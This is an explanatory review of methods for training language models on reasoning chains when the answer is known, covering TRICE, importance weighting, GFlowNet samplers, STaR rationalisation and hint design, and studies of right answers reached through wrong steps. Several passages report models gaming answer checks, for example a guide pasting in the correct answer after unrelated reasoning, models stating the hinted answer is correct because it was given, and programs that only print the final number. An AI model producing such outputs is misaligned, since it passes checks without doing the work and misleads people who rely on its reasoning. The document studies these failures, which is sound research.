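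The paper's discussion lists rejection sampling among the baselines that TRICE outperforms on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. But in the paper's GSM8K table, rejection sampling beats TRICE by 3.2 points in greedy accuracy and 4.7 with voting. The conference version has the same numbers and the same claim. The claim holds on BIG-Bench Hard, where TRICE averaged 72.8% against 64.6% for rejection sampling, though two tasks, Web of Lies and Geometric Shapes, account for about 43% of that gap.

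The GSM8K comparison was not a clean test of the two samplers either. Both methods wrote the same number of chains per round, but rejection sampling made four attempts at each of 32 problems, while TRICE made one attempt at each of 128. Rejection sampling also used a tenth of TRICE's learning rate, because it became unstable at the higher one. TRICE reached high training accuracy much sooner but still finished behind rejection sampling. A likely reason is that PaLM 2-M could already solve many of the training problems. At a 60% success rate, at least one of four attempts succeeds 97% of the time, so a memory of old successes can add little. A memory should help more where successes are rare, but the GSM8K results don't show this.

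Exact sampling also keeps spurious chains, and Phan and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. Samantha's surname is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. If Bobbie's lost two letters, it would be twice as long as Jamie's surname, Grey. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's surname has 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 and Samantha's has 7. The trained model counted five letters in "Grey", doubled that to 10, forgot to add back the two letters, and also got 7. The two mistakes cancel, so a final-answer filter accepts the chain and TRICE would train on it. Phan and colleagues saw fewer such cases on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many answers are multiple-choice and easier to guess correctly, but did not measure how often they occurred.

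### Importance weights and vanishing chains

If answer-blind attempts rarely succeed, one could let a guide that sees the answer write all the chains, then correct for the guide's preferences. Importance weights make the correction. Each chain from the guide q gets the weight

w(z) = p(z, y | x) / q(z | x, y),

and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. A chain that the guide writes ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. With enough samples, the weighted chains reproduce the posterior. Reweighted wake-sleep, an older method for models with hidden variables, trains both the model and the guide on such weighted samples.

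When Phan and colleagues tried this, the chains sometimes shrank until they were empty. Their explanation starts with how a chain is weighted. Its weight is the product of one ratio per token, the model's probability for that token divided by the guide's. This ratio averages exactly 1 over the guide's own samples. But where the two models disagree, it is usually a little below 1, and rare large values bring the average back up.

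Suppose the ratio is 0.95 for 999 tokens in a thousand and about 51 for the remaining one, which gives the required average of 1. Nine out of ten 100-token chains contain no high-ratio token, and each of these has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.006. A 20-token chain without one has a weight of 0.95^20, or 0.36, which is 60 times as much. In a small sample, the short chains that reach the answer get nearly all the weight, whatever their quality. The model and the guide learn from them and write shorter chains, and the next round favours the shortest of those. A larger sample would eventually include chains with high-ratio tokens, but the sample size needed grows quickly with chain length. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this collapse into short chains, but the guide then learned to paste in the right answer after unrelated reasoning.

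Zhou and colleagues had the same problem in 2025, with chains thousands of tokens long. They replaced the product of the token ratios with its geometric mean, which in the example is 0.95 for both short and long chains. This removes the penalty on length and much of the noise, but the weighted chains no longer reproduce the posterior exactly, even with unlimited samples.

They also change how the guide learns. A guide that trains on its own chains can drift into leaking the answer into its reasoning. In their algorithm, the model instead writes chains without seeing the answer, and the guide learns to imitate each one in proportion to how often it leads to a right answer. But these examples effectively come from rejection sampling, so on a problem that the model never solves unaided, the guide has to generalise from the problems that the model does solve.

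Zhou and colleagues trained on 16,710 mathematics and programming problems and tested on five sets of competition mathematics. The scores below are averages for a model that started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's own chains | 51.4% |
| Full method, guide sees the answer | 55.7% |
| Same method, chains written without the answer | 48.2% |

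Letting the guide see the answer added 7.5 points, and without the answer the method did worse than plain fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that an answer-conditioned guide can supply better training chains than answer-blind sampling. But every problem in the dataset came with a long solution from a stronger reasoning model, and the training mix included that solution alongside the guide's highest-weighted chain. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the guide would help someone who has only questions and answers. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes the underlying trade-off. Answer-blind sampling wastes attempts on hard questions, while a guide that sees the answer learns under conditions the model won't meet in use.

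Some methods resample chains in a similar way without a known answer. In *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a 0.2-billion-parameter model that writes its chain from a set of adjustable "thought" vectors. The model writes a chain, an optimiser adjusts the vectors to make that chain more likely, and the model writes again. After 30 rounds it keeps the most likely chain. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.9% to 31.5%. Kong and colleagues rely on likely chains being correct, which they expect only if the training solutions were good. Resampling can evidently help without a reference answer, so a gain from a method that uses one isn't necessarily due to the answer.

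### Training a sampler

Hu and colleagues train a language model to generate samples from the posterior directly, one token at a time. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. The reward is p(z, y | x), which the original model can compute for any finished chain. The posterior is this reward divided by p(y | x), which is constant for a given problem, so sampling chains in proportion to the reward is the same as sampling from the posterior.

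The training objective compares different places to stop the same chain. Let R_i be the reward for stopping after token i, and R_j the reward for continuing to token j and stopping there. If the sampler q is right, its probabilities for the two finished chains are in the same ratio as their rewards:

q(tokens i + 1 to j) × q(stop after j) / q(stop after i) = R_j / R_i.

The algorithm takes the logarithm of each side, squares the difference, and reduces the sum of these squares over all pairs of stopping points. Since p(y | x) cancels from the ratio of rewards, the algorithm does not have to estimate it.

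A toy experiment shows that reward-maximising methods behave differently. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers up to 100. Its choices were heavily skewed. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, taught it to give valid numbers but left the skew, since every valid number earned the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to below 0.0001.

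Their arithmetic experiment used the same model on sums such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. The model had a calculator that could evaluate only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The training data was 1,000 questions with answers and 50 more that also had worked chains, and every question had three or four numbers. The sampler took only the question as input, so it could also work on new problems. The known answer was used only in the reward.

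| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning on worked chains | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked chains | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, no worked chains | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

Hu and colleagues credit the success to matching the whole distribution, whereas PPO settled on a few high-reward strings. Their printed examples make this explanation hard to accept in full. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, a chain that copies the question has a log-reward of −2.39, and the correct step-by-step chain has −11.72. A sampler that matched the target would write chains in proportion to their reward, so it would write the copy about 11,000 times as often as the correct chain. Their sampler gets 75% of four-number problems right, so it has probably not matched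 its target. The worked chains may have kept it near good solutions.

The last row of the table supports that reading. During training, the sampler kept revisiting a store of past chains, which began with the 50 worked chains. Without them, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model with 20 examples in its prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding good chains. They had expected methods like TRICE to struggle on problems that require hard exploration, and GFlowNet training to handle them by exploiting regularities across problems. In their own experiment, GFlowNet training succeeded only when the store began with worked chains.

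## Putting the answer in the prompt

Hu and colleagues needed 50 worked chains to start their sampler. Another way to get chains for unsolved problems is to put the answer in the prompt and have the model write reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation and introduced it as one half of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). In the other half, the model attempts problems without seeing the answer, and a filter keeps the chains that reach the correct final answer.

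### One round of STaR

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a dataset of questions with reference answers, and a few worked examples. Each round has six steps.

1. The current model attempts every training question, with the worked examples in its prompt. It decodes greedily, so each question gets one chain.
2. A final-answer filter keeps the chains that end in the reference answer.
3. For each question the model failed, the reference answer goes into the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new chain in the same style.
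4. The filter keeps the new chains that end in the reference answer.
5. The algorithm deletes the hint and stores the question, the new chain and the answer, as if the model had written the chain unaided.
6. Fine-tuning on both sets of chains produces the model that writes the next round's chains. It always starts from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving.

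Suppose the model's greedy chain for the truck problem multiplies the hours and ends in 350, and the filter rejects it. For word problems, the hint is the final answer in parentheses right after the question, so the new prompt ends with "(275)". The model might now write the valid chain, the spurious chain with the invented stops, or the pasted chain, all of which pass the filter. If it gets 350 again despite the hint, the truck problem contributes nothing to this round.

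Deleting the hint does no harm if the stored chain is valid, because every line follows from the question. But if the stored chain is the one that invents stops, fine-tuning teaches the model to subtract 75 kilometres in a problem that mentions no stops. The 75 is the difference between 350 and the hinted answer, 275, which the fine-tuned model won't be given.

Training without hints can also make a model worse at using them. Zelikman and colleagues saw this happen gradually when they left the worked examples out of the prompt after the first round. When they added some hints to the training data to prevent it, the model learned to treat the hinted answer as always right. For example, one question was where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model's output included the reasoning that people wait for flights at airports, but its final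 answer was "train station", the option marked as correct.

### Why use the failed problems?

Zelikman and colleagues use rationalisation mainly because a failed problem otherwise gives no training signal. The filter discards the failed chain, so the model can improve on that problem only if training on others happens to help. Once a round solves nothing new, the next round trains on much the same data and the loop stalls. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because rerunning the same model gives the same chain. Rationalisation brings the hard problems into the training set. Each rationalised chain may also teach the model more than an ordinary one, at least in the first round, since greedy successes come from the problems where the model is already most confident.

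It may be better to search for reasoning chains given both the question and the answer, p(z | x, y), than given the question alone, p(z | x). A model that knows the answer can work backwards from it, or check whether each step makes the conclusion more likely. But a model prompted with the answer doesn't sample from the exact posterior, and the hint can lead it to invent steps as well as to find a valid chain.

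STaR describes rationalisation in reinforcement-learning terms as an off-policy estimate, meaning that it uses chains from a different distribution than the one being trained. Correcting for this difference requires importance weights, which STaR doesn't use. A chain that the model would write once in a billion attempts without the hint therefore counts as much in training as one it would write half the time.

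### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, the model that Hu and colleagues later used. GPT-J was weak even for 2022, and its scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparison between training with and without rationalisation is still useful.

The clearest gain was in adding two whole numbers of up to five digits each. GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right with worked examples alone, and 32% after one round with rationalisation. Without rationalisation, it was generally poor at sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With rationalisation, it learned several lengths at once and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with no written steps reached 76.3%. In a further run that added longer sums from about the 20th round, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained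 on.

Some of the fast start may be due to heavier training. The run with rationalisation began with 300 training steps instead of the default 40. Zelikman and colleagues note that starting with 300 steps without rationalisation made the model overfit on one-digit sums, which were nearly all it could solve. Rationalisation therefore helped partly by supplying enough varied examples to train on for longer.

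The other two tasks were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The last two rows of the table give the share of training problems that supplied a chain for the final model.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
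| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training problems solved unaided (with rationalisation) | 78.2% | 28.2% |
| Training problems rescued by the hint | 8.5% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalisation brought GPT-J's accuracy close to the 73.0% achieved by a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points, which Zelikman and colleagues say is not a substantial improvement.

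### What the GSM8K result can show

A gain of 0.6 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems means about eight more problems solved. The standard error of a score near 10% is about 0.8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gain of that size.

The two runs also differed in length, since the run without rationalisation took 36 rounds and the result with rationalisation took ten more. By the end, the model with rationalisation solved 28.2% of the training problems unaided, against 25.0% for the model without. That gave it ordinary chains for about 240 more problems, while the hint added chains for about 37. The extra ordinary chains could account for the whole gain. They may be a benefit of rationalisation or may only reflect the extra rounds, and the experiment can't separate the two.

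In the later conference version of the paper, Zelikman and colleagues report that rationalised chains covered 1.2% of the training problems, or about 90, and that the run took 12 extra rounds. These figures differ somewhat from those in the earlier version, but the accuracies are the same.

In either version, the hint almost never worked. If the model attempted every training problem in the last round, as the algorithm prescribes, it failed more than 5,000 of them. With the answer in the prompt, it wrote a chain ending in that answer for only 1% or 2% of those failed problems. The same calculation gives 39% on CommonsenseQA. One possible reason for the difference is that every worked example for GSM8K reaches the final number by calculation. A weak model that imitates these examples may report the result of its own arithmetic and ignore the number in parentheses.

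The GSM8K result is therefore evidence that GPT-J could rarely use this kind of hint on word problems. It provides very little evidence about whether rationalised chains are good training material, because GPT-J produced hardly any. Stronger models produce far more. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to build a STaR-style training set in which 45.8% of the chains came from hints, but training on it gave a score four points lower than training on the unaided chains alone.

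### How much the answer gives away

The three tasks differ in how much of the chain a model can get from the answer. In the addition task, GPT-J wrote its steps on a scratchpad with a fixed layout. For 624 + 259, it works from right to left, recording the digits of the total so far and the carry: first 3 with a carry of 1, then 83, then 883. If 883 is in the prompt, the model can copy its digits into the scratchpad one at a time and only has to work out the carries and the layout. The answer contains most of the chain, and there is only one correct way to fill in the rest. When the prompt didn't include the answer, a mistake in the scratchpad was extremely likely to produce a wrong total, so the final-answer filter was a good check on the steps, though it was a somewhat weaker check when the prompt did include the answer.

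In CommonsenseQA, each question has five answer options, and the chain is a sentence or two supporting the answer. Random guessing passes the filter 20% of the time, and simple word association about 30%. With the hint, the model only has to name the marked option. One question asks where a town's courthouse is likely to be. In the hinted chain, the model states that the capital city is where a state has its capital, and concludes that the answer is the centre of town. Zelikman and colleagues say the hinted chains sometimes look more like template-matching than reasoning, but judge them generally about as good as those the model wrote without a hint before fine-tuning.

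Such chains could still improve the score. Each one ends in the correct option, so fine-tuning on it teaches the model the answer to that question even if the reasoning is empty. Training on answers alone took GPT-J to 60.0% on CommonsenseQA, so answers clearly help even without reasoning. Rationalisation added correct answers for another 8.5% of the training questions, and these may explain part of the 3.7-point gain. A control with the same extra answers but meaningless chains would show how much the reasoning contributed.

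Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanations above the original model's than the reverse. But the model was trained without rationalisation, so this result is not evidence about hinted chains.

The answer helps the model least on GSM8K. Knowing that the truck travels 275 kilometres doesn't directly reveal the speed of 50, the total of 5.5 hours or the order of the steps. The model still has to find a derivation, which GPT-J could rarely do with or without the answer. Of the three tasks, GSM8K is also the closest to using a known answer to fix a wrong solution, so the gains on addition and CommonsenseQA are weak grounds for expecting rationalisation to work for that purpose.

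### Sampling at a higher temperature instead

An alternative to showing the model the answer is to sample more attempts at a higher temperature and keep those that reach the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and consistently got worse models than with STaR's ordinary attempts alone. Sampling this way produced many more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on those chains made the model generalise worse. On addition, the scratchpads became nonsense and the model stopped improving. Sampling also took more compute, since ten attempts require about ten times as much generation as one.

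In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report the opposite. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems, using repeated sampling and a filter. In preliminary experiments, rationalisation substantially increased right answers with wrong reasoning, so they left it out of their method. Phan and colleagues also found that sampling did better on GSM8K, where it beat STaR by 24 points on the same PaLM 2 model.

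Both findings could be true of the models concerned. Suppose a model writes a valid chain with probability α, and each invalid chain has probability ε of ending in the right answer anyway. The spurious share of the chains that pass the filter is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε at 1%, this share is about 1% when α is 50% and about 50% when α is 1%. GPT-J's α on word problems was tiny, so its successes would mostly have been spurious. Sampling from a stronger model finds more valid chains. A stronger model may also be better at writing plausible reasoning towards an answer given in its prompt, which would make rationalisation riskier.

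In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same formula's prediction on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed an automatic check, then had human experts grade a sample of the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% to be false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models doing the same grading reported much lower rates, at most 24.4%, so an automatic judge can miss many of these errors.

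*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found a similar pattern with a 62-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Under greedy decoding, about 8% of the right answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. The estimated share was 30% among problems where the majority vote failed and only one of 256 samples had the right answer.

These figures support Zelikman and colleagues' warning about sampling, but they don't show that rationalisation is better. The spurious share rises because the problems get harder, and rationalisation is used on problems the model has failed. A fair comparison would have people grade sampled and hinted chains for the same failed problems.

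### Other kinds of hint

Zelikman and colleagues point out that there is no single obvious way to turn an answer into a hint, and later pipelines have used several. The examples below show five kinds of hint for the truck problem.

| Hint | What the model sees besides the question |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 275 |
| Worked solution | 100 ÷ 2 = 50. 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. 5.5 × 50 = 275. |
| Masked solution | 100 ÷ 2 = M. 2 + 3.5 = N. N × M = P. |
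| Failed attempt and answer | The chain that ends in 350, and the answer 275 |
| Derive first | 275, with an instruction to solve the problem from scratch and state the answer only at the end |

Adding only the answer to the prompt can produce chains that cite the answer instead of reasoning towards it. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) used a version of STaR to classify security detections, and the model often wrote that the answer was provided and was therefore correct. The paper addressed this with a much more detailed prompt and a second language model that kept only explanations that read like independent analysis. These changes remove open references to the hint, but they don't establish that the analysis is independent, since a model can work towards an answer without mentioning it.

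*See, Think, Learn* (2025) gives the model the correct option for a multiple-choice question about an image and has it explain why each of the others is wrong. Training then leaves the answer out of the prompt, as in STaR. But the method uses only questions the model has already answered correctly, on the assumption that it understands them, so it doesn't correct wrong solutions.

A worked solution contains far more information than an answer. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, wanted solutions that mix text with Python code for the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, which already come with solutions in words. They put those solutions in the prompt of Mixtral, an open-weight model, hoping it would translate them into code. The model reached the right answer on many more problems, but often by copying it, with programs that only printed the final number. These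 solutions were hard to filter out because the copying took so many forms.

They then masked the solutions, replacing every calculated number with a letter and leaving the numbers from the question in place. This kept the method visible but left the calculations to the model. With 224 samples per problem, the share of MATH training problems with at least one right answer rose from 80.1% to 85.9%. On GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement, it rose from 99.1% to 99.9% with 128 samples. This hint is almost the reverse of STaR's, because it shows the method and hides the answer. It makes copying the answer much harder, but it needs a worked solution for every problem.

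Rao and colleagues give the model its own failed attempt along with the answer. If two ordinary attempts fail, the model has to find where its reasoning went wrong and write a corrected chain. Their pipeline then strips the final answer from the new chain and has the model finish it greedily from the question and the remaining steps. It keeps the chain only if the model reaches the reference answer again. This is weaker than a check that the reasoning entails the answer, which is how Rao and colleagues describe it. Like scoring a chain with its final answer removed, it should catch the pasted chain but would probably miss the invented stops.

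The easiest change is to the instruction. Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. This recovered most of the accuracy that their student models lost when the instruction was to write towards the answer.

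## Are the steps correct?

Whatever hint the prompt contains, the usual check on the new chain is a final-answer filter, which ignores the steps. Checking the steps requires a definition of a correct step. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) gives a typical one in its instructions to a model that marks mathematics. Under this definition, a step is correct if everything in it is right and it is consistent with the problem and all earlier steps. A step that builds on an earlier error is incorrect, even if its own arithmetic is right.

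By this standard, only the first of the five steps in the truck problem's spurious chain is correct, yet the chain passes the final-answer filter. The first step gives the speed as 50 km/h. The second, 2 × 3.5 = 7, is a true equation, but the travel time is not 7 hours. The third, 7 × 50 = 350, uses that wrong time, and the last two rely on stops that the question doesn't mention.

Studies report errors either per step or per chain, and the two rates can be very different. If 5% of steps are wrong and the errors are independent, about 23% of five-step chains contain at least one error. Most figures below are per chain and give the share of right-answer chains with at least one wrong step.

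### People, reference solutions and judging models

Human marking is the usual standard for checking steps, but people disagree even about school arithmetic. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had two raters mark 200 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from each of several models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For one model, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one rater found an error in 31.7%. The published error rate of 19.8% is the average over raters.

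Studies also differ in what they count as an error. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let their annotators overlook minor slips that don't affect the answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat such slips as a category of flawed solution. Their example is a chain that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. That chain could pass in the first study and fail in the second. Harder problems are also harder to annotate, and Mang and colleagues had to discard four that their annotators couldn't follow or weren't sure about.

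A second method compares the chain with reference reasoning. This takes little work once someone has written the reference, but a valid chain can solve the problem differently. If the reference solution to the truck problem adds the hours, a chain that adds the two distances will match it poorly. The program that Puduppully and colleagues used avoids this by working from a full list of which quantities depend on which and accepting the steps in any workable order. It checks that each step uses the right inputs and does its arithmetic correctly, but not that it uses the right operation. A chain that multiplied the truck's hours instead of adding them would pass, since it combines the right two numbers and 2 × 3.5 is 7.

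Judging models can mark thousands of chains, but only some do it well. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their human annotators and got an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are flawed with the share of flawed chains that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.) On a similar task, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored about 0.55, and a model of that size trained to mark against a list of criteria for each problem scored 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models detected flawed solutions poorly.

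Models that judge solutions can miss a flawed step when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested models on mathematical solutions with trivial reasoning flaws and right answers. Frontier models scored as low as 48% at judging these solutions, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. People were only 6% worse at marking such solutions than at solving the problems. The models often worked out the answer themselves, saw that it matched, and then explained away the flawed step. A judge that works this way repeats the final-answer filter with more computation, and every answer-conditioned chain that reaches the judge has already passed that filter.

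The result can also depend on how uncertain steps are counted. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used a judging model to compare a Qwen3-8B model before and after fine-tuning on another model's GSM8K chains. The judge labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The fine-tuned model's step-error rate is 3.1 points higher than the original's if all uncertain steps count as correct, and 15.9 points higher if they all count as wrong. The judge was given the problem, the right answer and a single step, so in the truck problem it would have had to assess 7 × 50 = 350 without any earlier step showing where the 7 came from.

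### Explaining known answers to multi-hop questions

The most direct test of answer-conditioned steps comes from question answering, not arithmetic. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gave models questions with their correct answers and asked them to explain why each answer was correct. It used two sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts, and both sets include reference reasoning.

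*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes both datasets. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and a typical question is "In which city was the director of this film born?" MuSiQue chains together two to four simpler questions, and each extra step is another chance to fail. The ICML study used HotpotQA with R4C, which supplies reference reasoning for it.

In the study, each model first answered the questions without seeing the answers, and the questions were sorted into those it answered correctly and those it didn't. The model then wrote explanations for both groups, in one condition given only the answer and in another also given supporting evidence. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning even for questions the model had answered correctly on its own, which suggests that bad explanations don't come only from a lack of knowledge.

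Evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA. Its effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent, perhaps because the model still has to join more facts in the right order. Incorrect explanations commonly left out key facts, used faulty reasoning, or added irrelevant reasoning. In the film example, an explanation that never names the director is missing the middle link, which the name of the city doesn't supply.

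These results apply only partly to word problems. A word problem normally states all its facts, so it is closer to the condition with evidence, and a missing fact is less likely to cause an error. The reasoning can be faulty in either setting. Some explanations that didn't match the reference may also have used different but valid reasoning. The results compare kinds of question and kinds of hint, so they don't show whether seeing the answer made the reasoning worse.

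### The same models with and without the answer

In a pilot study for CRAFT, a method of merging several chains into one, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with and without the answer. The researchers reasoned that if models take wrong steps because they are unsure of the answer, supplying the answer should help. They tested four small or inexpensive models on two benchmarks.

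In the first, PRMBench, the model reads a mathematical solution with a planted error and marks each step, rather than writing a chain itself. Ling and colleagues used 600 such solutions, and in one condition added a line with the correct final answer. The table gives the share of all steps each model marked correctly and the share of wrong steps it caught.

| Model | All steps, no answer | All steps, with answer | Wrong steps, no answer | Wrong steps, with answer |
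|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 81% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 79% | 80% | 61% | 61% |

Ling and colleagues split the planted errors into three groups and tested four models on each group, with and without the answer. Having the answer made no significant difference in eleven of the twelve tests, and in the twelfth it produced a gain of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-nano caught more wrong steps when it had the answer, but it also rejected more correct ones. All four models missed more than a third of the planted errors, with or without the answer.

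In the second benchmark, ROSCOE, the models wrote their own chains for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and automatic measures scored them. The main comparison pooled four scores: how closely the steps match the problem text (which ROSCOE calls faithfulness, in a different sense from the one used here), two measures of how much of the problem's information the chain uses, and grammar. On GSM8K, showing the answer lowered the pooled score for all four models, by 0.003 to 0.010. On CosmosQA, a multiple-choice reading test, it raised the score by 0.004 to 0.009. Ling and colleagues attribute that rise mostly to copying, because ROSCOE compares each step with a text that includes the correct option. Showing the answer had no consistent effect on the other two datasets.

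They conclude that wrong steps come from the structure of the reasoning and not from uncertainty about the answer. The GSM8K result is too weak to support that, because the drop is tiny and the pooled scores measure wording more than validity. The truck's spurious chain is grammatical and uses every number in the question, so it might score well. A score outside the pool, for how well a chain covers the steps of the human-written GSM8K solution, rose by 0.02 to 0.04 for all four models when they had the answer. GSM8K was also too easy. Ling and colleagues dropped it from their main experiments because the two models they used were already close to the maximum score on it. The pilot therefore mostly concerns problems that the models could solve anyway, whereas rationalisation is for problems they have failed. It does show that a correct answer in the prompt brings no general improvement in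 reasoning.

### Right answers with wrong steps in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made the classic measurements for answer-blind chains on word problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. At test time it wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a vote or a scoring model picked one. The ranges in the last column run from errors that both raters found to errors that at least one found.

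| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Own chains that passed a final-answer filter | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning with a scoring model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |

The first row is essentially STaR without rationalisation. It gets almost as many answers right as training on human solutions, but more of its right answers seem to come from solutions with a wrong step. The ranges overlap heavily, so the size of the difference is uncertain. For comparison, the rate for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM with worked examples in its prompt was 14.0%.

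Some of these errors are only in the wording. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12. The statement is nonsense, but the calculation is correct. A chain like this is less worrying than one that invents stops, though a rater may mark both as wrong.

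Later models make fewer such errors on GSM8K but many more on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. The rate was 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and on two sets of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it was 32.2% and 51.8%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems that tested OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, both now old models. Only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with fully correct reasoning.

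Mang and colleagues classified the flaws in solutions to competition problems that reached the right answer. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a reward for right final answers.

| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 34 |
| Unsound method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
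| Generalises from a few cases without proof | 21 |
| "Miracle step": the right result appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Adds an unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Many of these chains leave out a needed proof, which is a different fault from a false calculation. School word problems rarely require proof, so the mix of faults in their chains is probably different.

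More capable models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which their small model's reasoning was flawed every time it got the right answer. GPT-5 reasoned wrongly in 4 of its 29 right answers to these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates don't generalize to ordinary problems, because the questions were chosen to invite bad reasoning.

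They also gave the small model 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, an American math competition. For 26.7% of the problems, it wrote at least one solution that Gemini judged sound. The share with at least one right answer was 31.2 percentage points higher. For the problems in this gap, resampling until the answer matched would have returned only chains that Gemini judged flawed.

### The argument from luck

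According to Uesato and colleagues, a wrong step in a mathematical solution usually leads to a wrong number, so a right number is good evidence that the steps are correct. A right answer is weaker evidence on a multiple-choice test with five options, where a guess is right 20% of the time. If half of a model's chains are valid and the invalid ones reach the right answer 20% of the time, about 17% of the chains that pass the filter are invalid. That share falls to about 1% if invalid chains reach the right answer only 1% of the time.

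Uesato and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. They gave it no human judgements of the steps, yet its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Apparently it was easier for the model to learn to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. That could happen only if correct steps and right answers usually went together. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics.

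The argument is sound for answer-blind chains on moderately difficult problems, and the 3.5% in *ProcessBench* is what we would expect from it. The argument is weaker for hard problems, where valid chains are rare.

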